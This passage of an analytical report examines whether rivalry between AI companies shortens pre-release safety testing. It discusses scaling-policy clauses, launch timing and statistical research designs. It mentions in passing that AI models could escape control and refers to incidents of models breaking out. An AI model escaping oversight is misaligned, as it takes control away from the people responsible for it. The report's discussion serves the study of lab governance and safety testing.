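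This resembles the race model, in which a leader can afford more safety when its lead is larger. But Anthropic gives a different reason. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. A company that only wanted to protect its sales could adopt the same rule, so we can't tell from the text which motive mattered more. Anthropic also wrote that the situation had "not yet arisen", so it was responding to pressure it expected rather than pressure it said it had already faced.

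Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also took competitors into account. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause. But from October 2024, the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without taking equivalent measures.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic employee takes "significant responsibility" for the change. The employee argues that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if others didn't. Someone who took part in the decision knows more about its motives than an outside critic, but also has a reason to defend it.

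The lead condition doesn't stop Anthropic from pausing in other cases. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it considered this appropriate. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic later delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly tied on the ECI in June, September and November, so the lead condition probably didn't require this delay. Researchers who inferred Anthropic's behaviour from that condition alone would have missed the delay.

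The policy could provide better evidence in future. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high but goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must describe in a risk report how it compared itself with them. If that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. A report without such a comparison would be some evidence that Anthropic had not formally relied on its rivals' behaviour, though the company can redact parts of the public version.

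### A test schedule that Anthropic relaxed

One of Anthropic's policy changes also fits the better-testing explanation. In October 2024, the company lengthened the maximum interval between comprehensive evaluations from three months to six. It said this was because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

However, Anthropic also disclosed that its latest evaluations were three days late and that some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The old schedule may therefore have made the evaluations worse, or it may just have been hard to meet. Neither explanation involves a rival. Evidence that the evaluations became more thorough after the schedule changed would support Anthropic's explanation.

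### Judging risk against a rival's model

These clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk, the amount of risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline can be a world without AI, a company's own previous model or a competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found explicit or implicit references to using competitors as the baseline in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks that companies had published by October 2025.

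Most of these references appeared as the gap between the leading companies closed. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened an exception that had been for extreme emergencies. Google DeepMind added a reference in February 2025, the same month that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon included references in their first frameworks, and OpenAI added one in April. But many companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, which could explain why several appeared that month.

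Google DeepMind also moved in the other direction in September 2025, while Google trailed OpenAI on the ECI, by removing a sentence under which its adoption of safety protocols could depend on other organisations doing the same. It kept a narrower provision that allows weaker security if other public models have similar capabilities and weaker security.

Williams and colleagues point out that none of the frameworks explicitly mentions a fear of competitive disadvantage. Anthropic and OpenAI justify their clauses by arguing that strict safeguards at one company achieve little if a similar model is available without them. The omission of competitive fear is only weak evidence against the race explanation, because a company has little reason to publish that motive.

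The companies' argument requires them to judge that a rival's model is dangerous enough, that its safeguards are weaker than theirs, and that lowering theirs wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk. These judgements are difficult because companies struggle to assess even their own models, and rivals may keep some safeguards secret.

The third judgement can be wrong even with perfect information. For misuse, it holds only if criminals know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both models together. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful health advice, become more common as more people use poorly protected models. For loss of control, if two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 percent.

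OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival should limit a race to the bottom, but misjudging a rival's safeguards could weaken that limit. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 out of 100 and a rival's score 40. OpenAI could go down to 41, and if every company followed the same rule and knew the others' scores, none would fall below 40. But if OpenAI mistook the rival's 40 for 30, it might go down to 31. If the rival then made the same 10-point mistake about OpenAI, it might go down to 22.

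Standards can also weaken without a careless rival, because each company may consider a small increase in risk acceptable. If six companies in turn each raised the total risk by 5 percent, it would end up about 34 percent higher. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. They also warn that a company that recognises a risk and later weakens its safeguards may be easier to hold liable for the harm. That possible liability gives OpenAI a reason to avoid the public acknowledgement its clause requires.

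These clauses describe different reactions to competition. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival is careless, so a close but careful rival wouldn't trigger it, whereas Anthropic's lead condition depends on how close rivals are. Race models mostly concern closeness, but the strongest pattern in the online AI race experiment was that players copied a rival's unsafe moves. If companies behave like those players, a study that measures only the capability gap could miss much of the effect of competition.

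### The "code red" before GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 is a better case than the policies because it involves an actual launch date. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on the ECI on 18 November 2025. In early December, The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He told them to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising.

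The Verge then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had planned GPT-5.2 for later in December but brought it forward because of pressure from Google and other rivals. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. OpenAI released it on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave reporters a different account at the launch. She said the company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months, and that the code red had helped but wasn't the reason it came out that week. Her account and The Verge's can both be partly true, since a long-planned model can come out a week or two early. Simo spoke on the record and knew about the decision, but she had an interest in presenting the launch as orderly.

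These reports are fairly good evidence for the first step of the race explanation, that a rival's success hurried a launch. They provide little evidence about the second, that the hurry made OpenAI less careful. The employees reportedly wanted more time to improve the model, not necessarily to test its safety. OpenAI could also have kept its tests intact by cutting other work, running automated evaluations in parallel or accepting a less polished product. Researchers could check by comparing a test plan from before the code red with the tests OpenAI ran, but they don't have such a plan.

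The invitations reportedly sent early for GPT-4o's launch party are more direct evidence of the second step, because they suggest that the launch date constrained the testing. OpenAI presented the model in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, but it would have had a reason to get ahead of the conference even with a large technical lead.

### What testers and executives can know

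Testers can reliably report how much time they had, but often not why they were given that much. The Financial Times' sources, who said OpenAI wanted to keep up with rivals, may have heard this from managers or inferred it from the rush. METR's on-the-record complaint about o3 was about access and did not address motive.

Leaks also exaggerate how often rivalry matters, because nobody leaks that a launch went ahead as planned. Suppose rivals hurry 2 launches out of 20, and each of those 2 has a 50 percent chance of leaking. On average, the public would hear of one launch that rivals hurried and none of the 18 they didn't. Someone who counted only the leaks would conclude that rivals hurry every launch.

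Executives know their motives better than outsiders do, but they usually have a purpose in speaking publicly. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. The disadvantage is plausible, and the pause, like the later shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, shows that OpenAI can choose caution under pressure. But OpenAI made this statement while proposing common safety standards, which it argues would protect careful companies from such a disadvantage, so it had a reason to emphasize it.

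An executive who already wants to drop an expensive test can use a rival as an excuse. So even if the executive blames competition in an email that looks sincere, the email doesn't prove that the company would have kept the test without that competition. It would be stronger evidence if the company had budgeted for the test before the rival's announcement and cancelled it soon afterwards.

### Records from lawsuits and inquiries

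Courts and regulators can obtain documents that companies would never publish, though the parties to a lawsuit choose which of them to highlight. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public an email of 25 May 2015 in which Sam Altman proposed the project that became OpenAI. Altman told Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He wrote this long before anyone asked him to justify a launch. The email shows that rivalry was part of OpenAI's purpose from the beginning. OpenAI had no models to test at that point, so the email does not show that rivalry later shortened any test.

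There is no known public record of that kind for the launch dates of GPT-4o, o3 or GPT-5.2. Companies' answers to the EU AI Office's questions of August 2026 may come closer, since they could show how much time testers had and what they examined. But the companies will have written those answers for a regulator that can fine them. Messages sent when managers were setting the launch dates would be better evidence of motive.

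## Research designs that could separate the explanations

The explanations differ in when caution should fall, at which companies and for which releases. The table gives each one's predictions.

| Explanation | Timing | Leaders and followers | Large and small releases | EU Code signatories and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rivals reduce caution | Testing shrinks after a rival closes in, or once managers expect it to | Leaders cut as their lead shrinks, or followers cut most, depending on the race model | Large releases lose testing too | Similar cuts, unless the Code limits them at signatories |
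| Smaller releases | Average testing falls as releases get smaller | No difference for releases of the same size | Large releases keep their long tests | No difference |
| Better testing | Testing shrinks when a new tool comes into use | No difference between companies with the same tools | Savings at every size, mostly for familiar risks | No difference |
| Regulation | Changes cluster around legal dates | No difference | Large releases get more outside testing, and small ones may qualify for less | Signatories change more |
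| More dangerous models | Testing grows near a danger threshold or after an incident | Leaders change first, because their models get there first | Large releases gain the most testing | No difference |
| Less testing closes the gap | Testing shrinks before the gap does | A follower's cut narrows the gap, and a leader's cut widens it | The days saved matter, not the size | If the Code lengthens tests, signatories lose ground |

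The predictions about release size are the easiest to check. If large releases are also tested less than before, a shift to smaller releases can't fully explain the decline in testing. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, says the company's external testing programme covers the most capable models "with the largest capability jumps" and hadn't tested the smaller Flash models. At Google, a rise in small releases would therefore lower the share of releases tested externally even if managers ignored their rivals.

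### One row for each release

All of the designs need the same dataset, with one row per release. Researchers should decide which releases count before they look at any testing data. In one of its analyses of progress, Epoch AI included the main numbered releases and left out minor variants, which is a suitable rule here.

| Field | What it measures | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the final checkpoint | When tests of the launched version could start | Rarely |
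| First internal use | How long staff used the model before launch | Rarely |
| Outside testers' first access | Start of the testing window | For some releases |
| Dates of preview and general launch | End of the testing window | Yes |
| Hours of testing by people and by machines, for each risk | Effort | Almost never |
| Time to consider the results | Whether a bad result could have changed the decision | Rarely |
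| Capability gain | Size of the release | Yes, after launch |
| Gap to rivals before testing began | Competitive closeness | Only for released models |
| Code status and government delays | Regulation | Partly; use of the Code's exemption isn't public |

The gap has to date from before testing began, because the gap at launch already depends on how long the company tested.

Even the public fields are incomplete. METR lists the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol it received, but not when it received them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, would fill one gap by requiring companies to report how long their safety teams had to consider the results before deployment. Companies get full credit only if they give a number, which can be approximate.

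Release dates can also be ambiguous. Google's external testers had an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "Preview 05-06", for "a number of weeks". If they started on 6 May 2025, as the label suggests, testing began 42 days before the general release on 17 June, but 42 days after Google first opened the model to the public on 25 March. Researchers need a rule for which launch date to use, and should record both.

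Outside access is also a weak measure of a company's internal testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. A company could cut its own testing from four months to two without changing when outsiders get access.

There is enough information on four of OpenAI's 2025 releases to compare METR's access with OpenAI's lead on the ECI when that access began. A negative lead means OpenAI was behind.

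| Model | METR's access (days) | OpenAI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 7 | 3.0 |
| o3 | 15 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 0 to 2.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | About 14 | About 3 |

METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release. This matches the EU Code's example of 20 business days and is an exception to the short testing windows since August 2025.

METR had less time for testing on average when OpenAI's lead was about 3 points than when it was smaller or negative, the opposite of what race models predict. But four releases and one tester are far too few to count against those models. The leads are also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, since Epoch AI gives o3 a range of 144 to 154. And METR considered Codex-Max an incremental improvement, so that model may have needed less testing regardless of OpenAI's lead.

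### A panel regression

A panel regression uses repeated observations of the same companies. Let *W* be the days of testing for a release, *P* the company's closeness to its nearest rival before testing began, and *S* the size of the release:

*W* = company effect + quarter effect − *b* × *P* + *k* × *S* + error

Here *b* is the number of days of testing lost for each point of closeness. The company effects remove lasting differences between companies, for instance if Anthropic always tests longer than xAI. The quarter effects remove anything that changes testing equally at every company, such as a new tool they all adopt at once.

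*b* is the effect of competition only if nothing else that changes at one company and not the others affects both its closeness and its testing. Reverse causality violates this condition, because a trailing company that tests for longer also looks further behind.

Quarter effects create another problem. If OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's nearest rivals, they are always equally close, so the regression treats a rise in closeness as a change common to both in that quarter and removes it. The estimate of *b* then comes mostly from Google, Meta and xAI, which are further from the lead. Researchers could replace the quarter effects with a smooth trend, but a sudden common change, such as the arrival of reasoning methods, could then distort the result.

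*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) is the nearest existing study. It examines 106 changes of flagship model at 12 developers, using ratings from LM Arena, where people compare models' answers. In each of eight categories, such as coding and maths, it compares the developer's gap to its best rival just before a release with how much the new model improved. Where the gap was 10 points larger, the new model improved by 4.8 points more. This shows that developers catch up where they are weak, but it does not show whether they test less.

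One of the checks Raman and colleagues ran would be useful in a study of caution. If a model scores too low by chance, both the gap before the next release and the improvement after it look too large. They corrected for this, and their estimate barely changed. The same error would affect a study that measured days of testing per point of improvement, because the old model's score would help determine both the gap and the improvement.

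Raman and colleagues also separated a developer's own weakness from its rivals' strength, and found no evidence that stronger rivals led to a stronger next model. They could compare categories within the same quarter. This separation is harder with a single index such as the ECI, because nearly every company faces the same best rival at any given time. In a study of caution, it would reduce the problem of reverse causality, because a company's testing affects its own score much more directly than its rival's.

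They don't claim to have found a causal effect, because competition and model development "evolve jointly". The same is true of competition and testing.

### Surprise launches by rivals

An event study avoids some of these problems by focusing on sudden changes in closeness. For each unexpected launch by a rival, researchers would calculate:

effect = (testing of the next release − testing of the last one before the event) − (the same change at times without a surprise)

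Researchers can use a rival's launch to measure how competition affects testing only if managers did not expect the launch and nothing else that affects testing changed at the same time. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a launch, even with daily share prices. Markets reacted to R1 mainly four to seven days after its release, once people had seen usage data and outside analyses. They reacted almost immediately to Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. The main American share index fell by 1.5 percent in each period, but companies also reported earnings in both, and a war escalated during the second. Taboga therefore describes the falls without attributing them to the models.

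Neither the R1 launch nor the Kimi K3 launch would be a good event for studying how competition affects testing. OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after R1, so most of o3-mini's tests were probably over before R1 came out. Kimi K3 came out in the same month that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so any change in OpenAI's next tests could be a response to the launch or to the break-in.

Share prices are a poor measure of how much a launch increased competition. The chipmaker Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent after DeepSeek released R1, mainly because the model seemed cheap to train, which led investors to expect lower demand for chips. Comparing launches with earlier forecasts of rivals' release dates and benchmark scores would be a better way to identify surprises.

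### A model of time to release

A rival can also launch while a company is still testing. Comparing tests that overlapped with a rival's launch to tests that did not would be biased, because longer tests leave more time for a rival to launch. If rivals launch at random, once every 30 days on average, a 7-day test has a 21 percent chance of overlapping with a launch, and a 28-day test has a 61 percent chance. Rival launches would therefore seem to lengthen testing even if no company reacted to them.

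A time-to-release model, which statisticians call a hazard model, avoids this by treating each day separately:

chance of release on day *d* = usual chance on day *d* × exp(*b* × *R* + *k* × *S*)

*R* is 0 until a rival launches and 1 from then on, so days before the launch count as days without pressure. *S* is again the size of the release. If a model in testing normally has a 3 percent chance of release each day, half of such models would be out after 23 days. If a rival's launch doubled the daily chance to 6 percent, half would be out after 12 days.

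The time-to-release model can also include AI systems that were never released. It counts the days on which a company could have released a system and didn't. A study of completed testing windows would omit GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, even though it is one of the clearest examples of caution.

This approach assumes that rivals don't tend to launch when a company's own model is ready. They may do so if the rival and the company both want to announce something before the same conference. The approach also requires the final checkpoint date for every model, including shelved ones, and companies rarely publish these dates.

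### Comparing Code signatories with Meta

The EU Code allows a difference-in-differences comparison:

effect of the Code = (signatories after − signatories before) − (Meta after − Meta before)

Suppose outside testing at signatories rose from 12 days to 18 after the Code, while at Meta, which didn't sign, it fell from 12 to 9. Meta's 3-day fall would be an estimate of how competition and everything else the companies had in common would have changed testing at the signatories without the Code. By that estimate, the Code would have added 9 days, the 6-day rise plus the 3-day fall it offset. This design can show how much of competition's effect the Code has hidden, but it doesn't separate competition from the other shared causes.

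Comparing Meta with the signatories works only if testing at both would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful because Meta chose not to sign and was well behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison would also depend on a few unusually large releases at one company.

### Instruments and two candidate shocks

An instrument is an outside event that changes how close a rival is and can affect a company's caution in no other way. If the event is as good as random, the estimate is a simple ratio:

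effect per point = change in the company's testing ÷ change in closeness

For example, if a power failure at a rival's data centre reduced closeness by 3 points and the company then tested for 6 days longer, each point of closeness would shorten testing by 2 days.

The government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was an outside setback for Anthropic, but it is probably a poor instrument for estimating how competition affects OpenAI's testing. The government also asked OpenAI to delay the wider release of GPT-5.6, reportedly because of similar worries about hacking, according to the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said the company would continue testing during the limited preview, so the request probably added testing regardless of any change in competition.

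Suppose the suspension reduced the pressure on OpenAI by the equivalent of 2 points, and OpenAI tested for 2 more days in response. If the government's request added another 12 days, the ratio would be 7 days per point instead of the correct 1.

To subtract the government's part, researchers would need to know when OpenAI would otherwise have launched. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government choosing the customers. OpenAI might therefore have done some of the extra testing anyway.

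Studying Google instead of OpenAI doesn't solve the problem, because the episode may have changed Google's safeguards directly, apart from any effect on competition. After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Google, Amazon and Microsoft to draft a shared way to judge the severity of jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards).

The suspension also left Anthropic's ECI score unchanged, so the change in closeness on that index is zero and the ratio can't be calculated. Usage would be a better measure here. Taboga uses traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, and a suspension would show up there within days. But OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and the suspension lasted less than three weeks.

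OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 could in principle be used as an instrument to estimate how competitive pressure affects testing at Anthropic or Google, since they gave both companies time to catch up or pull ahead. But the incidents behind the pauses could have made other companies more careful even if competition had stayed the same. Anthropic had similar incidents of its own, so if it tested its next model for longer, it may have been trying to avoid another break-out rather than responding to weaker competition. OpenAI also kept launching cheaper models, so it's unclear how much the pauses reduced competitive pressure.

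Both events are likely to make the effect of competition look larger than it is, because each set back one company and also gave the others a separate reason to be careful. A null result would therefore be more informative than a positive one. If the other companies didn't test for longer after either event, that would suggest competition has little effect on testing, at least over a few weeks.

A good instrument would have nothing to do with safety, affect only one company and last long enough to change a launch. A late chip delivery might qualify, but outsiders seldom hear about such delays, and the supplier may have delivered late to several companies at once.

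### Outcomes that competition shouldn't affect

Researchers can check any of these designs by repeating the analysis with an outcome that competition shouldn't affect but that the suspected confounder should. If competition appears to affect that outcome too, the design is probably picking up the confounder.

METR's evaluations of models that are already public might provide such an outcome, because no launch date limits them. METR evaluated DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's involvement and published the results 48 and 44 days after the models' releases, according to the dates on its list. If the time METR spends on such models fell as steeply as companies' testing windows, better testing would be a more plausible explanation for the shorter windows than hurry.

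The check doesn't work if competition affects the new outcome. For instance, more frequent launches give METR more models to evaluate, which could delay its reports even if each test took less time. METR's reports also don't always show when the work started, so a long delay may mean METR was busy with something else. Passing the check would only make one confounder less likely.

### How little data there is

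Five companies with 12 releases each would provide 60 rows, but releases by the same company tend to resemble each other because the same people, rules and habits shape them. Suppose the correlation between the testing of two releases by the same company is 0.3. For an exposure that varies mainly between companies, such as whether they signed the Code, the effective number of independent observations is:

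60 / (1 + (12 − 1) × 0.3) = 60 / 4.3 ≈ 14

To be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, a correlation must reach about 0.25 with 60 independent observations and about 0.53 with 14. Lowering the second threshold much would require more companies, because even an unlimited number of releases from the same five would provide less information than 17 independent observations.

A gap that changes from one release to the next is a better exposure because releases from the same company can be compared with each other, and company effects remove what they have in common. The number of useful observations can then be closer to 60.

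Missing dates weaken a comparison within companies more than a comparison between them. If testing windows were public for only four releases per company, the comparison within companies would lose two thirds of its data, while the comparison between companies would still have about 11 effective observations instead of 14. Missing dates could also bias both comparisons, since companies may be more willing to publish a long testing window than a short one.

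### Randomisation tests

The usual formulas for statistical significance can be badly wrong when a study has only five companies. A randomisation test avoids these formulas by recalculating the result many times with the exposure assigned differently, then counting how often the recalculated result is at least as large as the real one.

In the comparison of signatories with Meta, researchers would treat each of the five companies in turn as the only non-signatory. The p-value could not be below 0.20, because Meta would show the largest difference by chance one time in five. With a single non-signatory, reaching 0.05 would take at least 20 companies.

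In an event study, researchers could compare the change in testing after real surprise launches with the changes after 1,000 sets of randomly chosen dates from the same period. If only 30 of those sets were followed by a change at least as large, the p-value would be about 0.03. The test assumes that the surprise launches could equally well have happened on the other dates, and it doesn't remove confounders such as the Hugging Face breach.

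With so few companies, one of them can also produce the entire result. A study of pre-release testing should therefore repeat its analysis leaving out each company in turn, as Epoch AI did with individual models to see whether its conclusions about AI progress changed. If the effect disappears without OpenAI, it may still be real, but it describes OpenAI rather than the industry.

### Registering the analysis in advance

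Researchers can defend many different analyses. Three caution proxies, three measures of closeness, three possible delays before companies react and two definitions of a release already give 54. If competition had no effect, between two and three of these would still be expected to be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. A researcher who published only those could make a strong case that competition affected testing when it had not.

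Researchers can prevent this by publishing their plan before the data exist. The plan should name one main outcome and one measure of closeness, define a surprise launch, and predict whether leaders or followers will cut testing more, since race models disagree about this. Readers can then distinguish predictions from patterns found later, as they can with the online race experiment.

Registration is much less useful for old releases, because researchers already know how the reported testing windows changed. But new data arrive quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic alone would add about 14 main releases a year at their early 2026 pace.

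### The most informative study on public data

The best study outsiders could do is probably a preregistered event study of future releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Its main outcome would be the number of days outside testers had a model before its first public release, with government delays recorded separately. It would compare large releases tested soon after a surprise launch with similar releases tested at other times, and report results for leaders and followers separately.

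If both leaders and followers tested large releases less after a rival's surprise launch, smaller releases couldn't explain the cuts. Reverse causality would also be unlikely, because the launch came before the cuts and shorter tests at a leader would widen its lead. Better testing tools could still explain the cuts, unless those tools arrived at other times.

Such a study could detect only a large effect. METR's access to the four OpenAI models in 2025 averaged 16 days, with a standard deviation of about 9. With 14 releases in each group, the study would have a good chance of detecting a cut in access of about 10 days but would probably miss one of 5. Collecting that many releases would probably take several years because many testing windows stay secret. Testers could help most by publishing the date they first received each model, even if the rest of their agreement is confidential.

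### The study that needs company records

With company records, researchers could compare the tests a company planned with the tests it completed. For each release, they would need a dated test plan with hours for each risk, a log of completed tests, and every change to the launch date with the reason for it. The outcome would be:

share of testing cut = (planned hours − completed hours) / planned hours

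Researchers would compare releases that were in testing when a rival launched unexpectedly with releases at the same stage at other times. For each release, they would measure the share of the remaining planned testing hours that the company cut. Counting only the hours left on the day of the rival's launch, or at the same stage for the other releases, would keep longer tests from distorting the comparison. Suppose 200 hours were left and the company completed only 120 of them, a cut of 40 percent. If it normally cut 5 percent at that stage, the rival's launch would account for about 35 percentage points.

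This comparison deals with most of the rival explanations, because a plan written before the rival's launch already reflects the size of the release, the available tools, the law and what the company knew about the model's dangers. Researchers would still need to separate tests that managers dropped to save time from tests that early results had made unnecessary. They could use the log to do this if testers had to record why each test was dropped and who decided.

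The study would miss constant competitive pressure. A company that always fears its rivals may plan less testing and then complete all of it. Researchers could look for this by comparing plans for similar releases over several years, but the other explanations would then be harder to rule out.

Companies are unlikely to publish such records, but they could open them to an independent auditor who publishes only the combined results. The EU's AI Office could collect similar data from several companies, since signatories already have to describe the access and resources their testers had. It would also have to ask for the original test plans and the dates on which managers changed them.
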